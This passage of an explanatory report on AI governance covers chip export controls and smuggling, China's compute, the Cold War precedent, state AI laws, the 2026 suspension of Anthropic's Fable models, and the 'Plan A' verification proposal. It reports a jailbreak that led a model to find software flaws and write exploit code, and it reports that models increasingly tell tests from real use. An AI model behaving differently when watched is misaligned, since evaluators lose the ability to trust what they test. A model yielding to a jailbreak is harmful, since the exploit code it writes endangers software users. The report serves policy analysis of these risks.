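Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI estimated at about 25 per cent but thought could be as low as 10 or as high as 80. For example, if investigators had found 150,000 chips that had in fact reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent, and under 190,000 at 80 per cent.

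Two other studies produced similar figures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 450,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk's figure and Epoch AI's grey-market model both drew on the CNAS estimate.

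Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and the category includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues at the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis argue that the servers involved are too expensive to be ordinary ones. They put the power use of restricted Nvidia chips in China by late 2026 at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be around a million chips, if each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment use about 1.5 kilowatts. The figure is plausible beside Epoch AI's, since it covers almost another year, but much of the data behind it is private.

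The 660,000 chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the great majority of chips went where the United States allowed. But they made up roughly a third of the computing power in China, which is the more important figure for a policy meant to limit China's supply.

Chinese companies also add to their compute by renting chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including rented chips. By November 2026, Grunewald thought smuggled and rented chips made up almost half of China's AI compute. Renting was mostly legal before the new rule, so it was a gap in the policy more than a failure to enforce it.

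Even so, the controls had some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay this if they could easily get the same chips legally or find a good substitute. The closure of a supplier in 1995 similarly raised the price of methamphetamine. When chips are more expensive, a given budget buys less computing power.

The bureau has few people to enforce the controls. CNAS points out that its enforcement budget has fallen in real terms even though its responsibilities grew after 2022. The bureau sometimes depends on the seller for information. When American officials wanted to know where Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, was keeping its chips, Nvidia carried out the audit. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips, according to Grunewald, but later said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed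 denies smuggling. Nvidia probably knows more than anyone else about where its chips go, but Megaspeed was one of its large customers.

### Chinese chips and Chinese models

By early 2026 the Chinese company Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may differ from their speed in real use. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about four-fifths the rated speed of the H100, a chip Nvidia announced in 2022.

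China's bigger problem is making enough chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei would be able to make millions of chips in a year but would then run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IFP blames the controls on chipmaking equipment for China's failure to produce AI chips at scale. The two explanations are compatible, because making HBM also requires equipment that the United States and its allies restrict. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

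According to estimates on the same page, about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. The page also says that the new computing capacity sold worldwide doubles every nine months. The American share is about seven times China's, and growing sevenfold at that rate takes a little over two years. If a country's total compute determined how good its models were, China's models would be about two years behind.

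The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. One reason is that no company trains a model with a whole country's chips. American developers compete for chips and use many of them to serve customers, while a Chinese developer can put a large share of China's smaller stock into one model. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, write efficient software, and learn from American research and from the outputs of American models.

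Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so its small size doesn't show that they had no effect. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. A country also needs compute to run models as well as to train them, so one with few chips may train an excellent model but be unable to run millions of copies of it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to widen the gap in total compute and that people should judge them by that gap.

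### When market share overstates control

Dallas argues in *Rethinking Export Controls* that withholding a technology from China works only if the supply chain is linear, so that each stage has to pass through the one before it, and the final product is necessary for what China wants to achieve. If either condition fails, the chokepoint may be a "mirage". He therefore disputes officials' common practice of measuring a chokepoint by market share, which assumes that if American firms sell nearly all the world's chip-design software, withholding it must hurt China.

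Dallas thinks both conditions often fail in advanced technology, because firms develop products together in networks, share knowledge without selling each other anything, and cooperate even with competitors. A company cut off from one product can redesign its own products, reach the same goal another way, or take its research in a new direction. In his view, companies have more options than the two policymakers usually discuss, which are workarounds, such as stealing intellectual property or using shell companies, and trying harder to catch up through innovation.

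Chinese developers could get computing power by connecting a larger number of slower chips. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that connects 384 of its Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system used 72 much faster chips. Huawei's system performed more calculations in total but used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so for some purposes it could do without the best chips.

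But the same example shows where the supply chain is still linear. A system with five times as many chips needs a great deal of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in short supply. Nobody has found a good way around that shortage, or a commercial alternative to EUV machines for making the most advanced chips. Dallas's objection therefore applies better to the controls on finished chips than to those on memory and equipment.

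He also warns that when a control bars American firms from supplying a company, they can lose touch with the customers, suppliers and engineers connected to it, as well as losing sales.

### China's control of rare earths

China has its own chokepoint because it refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May. The United States responded by cutting off China's access to chip-design software, and both governments relaxed their restrictions that summer.

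The conflict widened in September, when the United States extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. In October China announced that foreign-made goods would need its permission if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, a requirement that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. Trump approved the H200 sales about five weeks later. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much the rare earth threat contributed to that decision, but American officials evidently took the threat seriously. When they tightened the chip rules in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times, they also prepared for a possible Chinese response.

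Cutting off the supply of magnets does harm sooner than cutting off the supply of chips. A car factory uses up magnets every day and may have only a few weeks' supply. A data centre that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, although competitors move ahead in that time.

China's rare earths are probably easier to replace in the long run than ASML's machines, because money alone could build new refineries much faster than a second ASML. Refining rare earths is difficult and dirty, but other countries gave it up largely because China did it more cheaply. After China restricted shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade or so. In 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed an American producer a minimum price, so that Chinese competitors could not bankrupt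 it by selling cheaply.

### The Cold War precedent

The United States and its allies have used similar export controls before. From 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of restricted items, such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. CoCom was never formalized by a treaty.

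The Western embargo seems to have delayed Soviet technology without stopping it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort and was therefore assessing a policy he had managed. He estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon after, the CIA revealed that the Soviet Union was catching up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits, because the embargo's member countries enforced the controls weakly. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

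According to the study, the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to keep the country behind in technology. Soviet agencies obtained a good deal of Western technology through purchases, espionage and smuggling, but Soviet industry was bad at adapting it and spreading its use. Chinese firms are good at both, so each chip or machine that gets past the controls is likely to be more useful to China than it would have been to the Soviet Union.

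CoCom's lists also kept growing. Members meant to restrict a few strategic items, but almost any advanced product has some military use, and American politicians gained by appearing tough. In 1976 a Pentagon study, the Bucy Report, recommended controlling the knowledge needed to design and make products as well as the products, which extended the controls much further into civilian industry. American officials have described the present controls as "a small yard with a high fence", but Dallas found that over 80 per cent of the more than 800 Chinese organisations put on the main American control lists since 1997 had been added since 2018.

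A longer list of controlled goods gives allies more trade to lose and more reasons to cheat. In 1987 American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machinery that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The companies did this even though their countries regarded the Soviet Union as a military threat and traded little with it. China threatens most American allies less directly, and many of their companies earn much of their income there. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, doesn't help because it lets each member make its own decisions and includes Russia.

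Very few firms can do the most difficult steps in chipmaking, which gives the present controls an advantage that CoCom lacked. CoCom had to restrict machine tools and computers that companies in many countries could make. Today's allies need to agree on the exports of perhaps a dozen companies, though those companies lose a great deal of money by complying.

A delay may also matter more in AI. If computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about sixfold in two years and a hundredfold in five, so a rival held back as long as Mountain estimated would fall very far behind in compute. But capacity cannot keep growing that fast indefinitely, and once growth slows, a country two years behind will have much less catching up to do.

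## What inspecting, limiting or halting advanced AI would require

Export controls affect which countries get AI chips, but they have little effect on what companies in permitted countries train, test and release. A government that wants to influence that has to deal with the developers or with what happens inside their data centres. The means of control it needs depend on its goal.

| Aim | What the government needs | Whose cooperation it needs |
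|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish safety plans and report incidents | A law, a small office, fines, protection for whistleblowers | A few developers that do business in its territory |
| Approve or block single models | Skilled testers, access to unreleased models, a legal power to stop a release | The developer, which holds most of the information |
| Cap or halt the development of more capable AI | Records of chips and their buyers, inspectors in data centres, a way to stop the chips | Every country able to train such models |

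### Duties to publish and report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who warn of serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

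Officials can enforce much of this without understanding AI very well, because they can check whether a company has published its plan and submitted its reports on time. But neither law requires developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model, and a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. Bad publicity and worried employees probably put more pressure on developers than fines do.

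The public also learns little about what happens before a release. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that companies disclose how far they have automated their own research and what has gone wrong in doing so. It notes that companies have no duty to disclose the vast majority of the information it recommends disclosing.

The federal government can also undermine state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes the administration as using litigation, grants and regulatory review to help the AI industry grow quickly.

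### The American ban on Claude Fable

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in software. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

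The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

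The government stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users within hours by sending just one letter to one company. The order left Americans free to keep using the models, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so it cut off both. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. With such checks, a developer could obey a similar order without shutting out its American customers, but it would have to collect more information about all its customers.

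The ban may have kept very little from hackers. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. One of the less capable models was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that an American order would not have covered. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reported that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

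One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) could not understand why an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, saying it had described its product "as a munition in every press release".

As with Volkswagen's diesels, the government could use its power to withhold permission as leverage to get other things it wanted. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

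Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Neither side had a settled standard for when a jailbreak is bad enough to justify a ban. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a clear and fair process. It argued that if the government imposed a ban over every narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has since begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If governments adopt the scale, the companies they regulate will have written much of the standard.

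### What testers can find out

A government that approves models one at a time has to test them, and it depends on the developer for nearly everything the tests require. Under the June commitments, Anthropic will give officials early access to important new models, assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, and supply some of the computing power. This help should make the tests better, but the arrangement also resembles the one at Boeing, where company employees did much of the checking and the regulator knew too little to notice what they had left out.

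Amazon's discovery shows that outsiders can find problems too, although Amazon is not a typical outsider because it is a large investor in Anthropic. Anyone with an account can test a released model, much as the West Virginia researchers could drive a Volkswagen with instruments on board. Outsiders have no such access to a model that a company uses only internally.

A model can also behave differently when someone tests it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model may learn to do this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work, but they need realistic examples of how people use the model, which the developer also has.

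### How Plan A would limit AI

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, which sets out a detailed proposal called Plan A for slowing AI down. The group was already well known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox write in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo that *AI 2027* had millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance.

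In Plan A the United States and China agree to limit AI together, because each fears that the other would gain by continuing alone. Neither trusts the other, so the plan relies on controls that each can check. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, sets out the main ones:

1. Factories that make AI chips register with the government and admit inspectors.
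2. Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
3. The chips go to registered data centres, which must be very secure against hackers.
4. Data centres that train models publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
5. Either government can halt the chips at any time, eventually through cryptographic software on the chips themselves and until then through cruder switches.

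Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the limit at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those models to work on making more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks it would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

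Inspectors could begin with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Countries could start this immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. A United Nations brief (2025) says inspectors could also verify, now or in the near future, how much computing power a country has and how it divides it between training and running models.

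Checking what the chips are computing is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in the data centres. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years. He wrote parts of the plan and has recommended grants to organisations developing the technology, so he is not a neutral judge.

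The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly by finding the very large data centres that hold them and otherwise by following sales records. That looks optimistic for China, where smugglers had supplied about a third of computing power by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Sales records are a poor guide to where those chips went, so inspectors would need the Chinese government's help to find them or would have to locate the data centres that hold them.

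The missing 1.5 per cent could also matter. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 per cent would be 30,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would use 45 megawatts, which is much easier to hide than a city's power use. Running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the threshold for SB 53. The AI Futures Project accepts that a country might hide this many chips, but calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

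### The comparison with controlled medicines

Many readers thought Plan A would create an Orwellian surveillance state. Alexander replies that its rules resemble those the United States already applies to medicines that can be addictive, such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. Alexander admits that the rules cause a lot of paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but most people who don't make, sell or take the drugs never notice the rules.

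AI chips should be easier to regulate than Xanax in one respect, because fewer and larger companies make them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and take the chip industry from an average level of regulation to one of the highest. He estimated that it would move from the 40th percentile of American industries for regulation to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted estimated a move from the 20th to the 95th.

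The comparison works less well for the parts of Plan A that involve another country. The US government can inspect its medicine factories without China's agreement, and no foreign government can switch them off. Alexander also points out that the American chip rules of January 2026 already impose similar checks. But those rules apply to companies that want to sell certain chips to China, while Plan A would cover every large data centre, including those that American companies build at home for American customers.

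Critics also worry that rules for AI chips would spread to ordinary computers. Alexander answers that an H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody has one in a laptop. Small chips are a poor substitute because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. The largest successful decentralised training run, with chips in several places, has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips rather than small ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly.

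But the line between AI chips and other chips is less clear than this suggests. In October 2023 the United States extended its export controls to the RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming graphics card that sold for about $1,600, because it was fast enough to be useful for AI. Plan A itself provides for controls on consumer hardware. If production of phones and computers were approaching about twice the present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might limit it with tradable permits or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so they could not train AI. Nobody would need a licence for a phone, but the critics are right that the plan could eventually reach beyond specialised AI chips.

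### Who decides where the ceiling goes

Several critics accept that governments could inspect data centres but doubt they would agree on what to do next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness about how companies train AI but calls the plan only half a deal, because it explains how to make computing power visible but lacks procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to judge whether a new model was safe enough to justify a higher ceiling, and one might want to go faster than the other.

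Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks either Washington or Beijing would reject the terms. Plan A lets Chinese firms see American algorithms and catch up, which makes it attractive to Beijing but very hard for Washington to accept. A deal that protected the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that a government that believed superintelligence was near might instead nationalise the AI companies, which would be a simpler promise for a politician to make.

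The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kokotajlo's view that it is worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to publish the plan. Friedman's objection is still serious because inspection can show whether a country is keeping an agreement but gives it no reason to sign one.

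### When the same model needs fewer chips

Every control based on computing power weakens as developers learn to reach the same performance with less of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly threefold a year. At that rate, if a model needs 100,000 chips today, developers could match it with 12,500 chips in two years and about 1,560 in four. The paper's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, would put the four-year figure between about 130 and 9,300 chips.

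According to Alexander, the price of a given amount of computing power also falls by about 30 per cent a year. If the computing power needed to train a model halves every eight months as well, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost less than $400,000 in four years.

A legal threshold therefore has to keep falling to cover the same capabilities. After four years at this rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The rules would then apply to companies and universities that nobody had thought of regulating when the law passed, even if the danger they were meant to prevent had stayed the same.

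*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, restrict dangerous research, and monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the chip limit leaves a wide margin for algorithms that need less computation. But sixteen chips at $30,000 each cost less than half a million dollars, so inspectors would have to deal with many laboratories and small firms from the start.

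The old rate of algorithmic progress may not continue for people with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested some of the main improvements from 2012 to 2023 at small scale. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient over that period, but the small-scale experiments and a survey of other research could explain a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from improvements that help much more in large training runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A secret project with a thousand chips may therefore benefit much less from new algorithms than a company with a hundred thousand.

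A halt could also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. Plan A is meant to get most of its improvement from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, since algorithms spread easily. But it also makes all AI research public, so anyone running a hidden project could read about any improvements the official companies found.

### Distillation and open weights

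A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, to copy much of a frontier model's ability without paying to train one from scratch. Limits on chips therefore constrain that developer less. The company that runs the stronger model can close the accounts of customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions, but those customers can divide the work among many accounts. A government could require companies to verify their customers, as banks do, but a company that wants to sell to millions of people cannot assume that every heavy user is copying its model.

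Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn once people have downloaded them. The US government could stop Fable because Anthropic ran it on computers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, a letter on the third day would not have affected copies already made, and anyone with a copy could have trained away the safeguards. Alexander expects open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months if trends continue. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government has far more power over new releases than the American government.

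Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but would leave existing ones alone, and nobody would search people's computers. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, although he suspects that few companies would give a model away once training one cost $10 billion. To prevent a few firms from controlling AI, the plan would require developers to publish their research, so that others with enough chips could build something comparable. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power each.

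Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban on open weights and ignore the rest. That seems reasonable, because the ban is a simple rule that helps existing companies, while the duty to publish research would require constant enforcement against them.

### Whether a long halt needs a police state

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) argues that falling costs would let ever smaller groups train dangerous models, so governments could sustain a very long pause only with something like a world government and extensive surveillance. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) makes a similar objection.

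Heninger replied that ordinary regulation had already held back nuclear power, human challenge trials and other technologies for decades in free societies. These cases show that a long halt does not always lead to tyranny. They are weaker evidence about AI, because none of these technologies became easy to do at home; building a reactor, for example, still takes about as much concrete and steel as it did in 1978.

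Simple extrapolation supports Barnett. If the compute needed for a given model kept halving every eight months for ten years, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need three. Governments could not control such a run by inspecting data centres. But nobody has shown that the trend can last that long, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that it overstates what people can do with a few chips.

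Alexander accepts part of Barnett's argument. He writes in *Introducing Plan A* that if ordinary academic hardware could train a dangerous model, no agreement between distrustful countries would work, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. Preventing hardware and algorithms from reaching that point might require measures that look authoritarian, or slower overall economic growth. Plan A is therefore meant to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. He also expects any deal to decay, as arms-control treaties have. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and several world powers less than three years after it was reached.

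Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. For the first few years, governments would mostly inspect large companies, and the comparison with Xanax seems fair. If a small group could later train a dangerous model on cheap equipment, enforcement would look more like the campaign against methamphetamine, with police searching for small laboratories. Alexander himself blames the ban on cocaine for no-knock raids and street searches. A government could reduce the danger of such policing by writing an end date into the law, so that officials would need a new vote to extend their powers to smaller computers.

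### Controlling what people do with AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should put less effort into limiting who can build powerful models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so keeping AI in few hands would require increasingly harsh measures. That would also concentrate power in a few companies, where a single failure could do great damage. They would rather make society resilient by strengthening the defences attackers have to get past, whichever model they use.

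One example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a polite message from a bank cannot determine whether the request comes from the bank or a thief, but an email provider can see that the same message has gone to a million people from a new address, and block it. The Fable case shows the same difficulty. Defenders and attackers both ask a model to find flaws in software, and when Anthropic tightened its safeguards, the new classifier blocked harmless programming requests more often.

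Governments already have many of the necessary controls, because regulators license banks, hospitals and airlines. Several of these controls also limit damage when something goes wrong. For example, a bank that makes customers confirm large transfers through a second channel reduces the harm a forged email can do, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Falling compute needs, distillation and open weights do not weaken such rules, because the rules do not depend on who has the model.

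This approach works best against harms that are frequent and limited, since banks and email providers can learn from the early attacks. It gives less protection if the first serious failure is catastrophic, the possibility that worries the AI Futures Project. Repairing old software and training hospital staff also take time, and a new model can spread in days. Temporary limits on a model could give defenders that time, as Anthropic tried to do by offering Mythos first to organisations that would use it to fix security flaws.

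Rules on use also leave out much of what developers do themselves. Banks and hospitals can refuse to buy a dangerous system, but they have no control over one that a company uses only in its own laboratory to design its next one.
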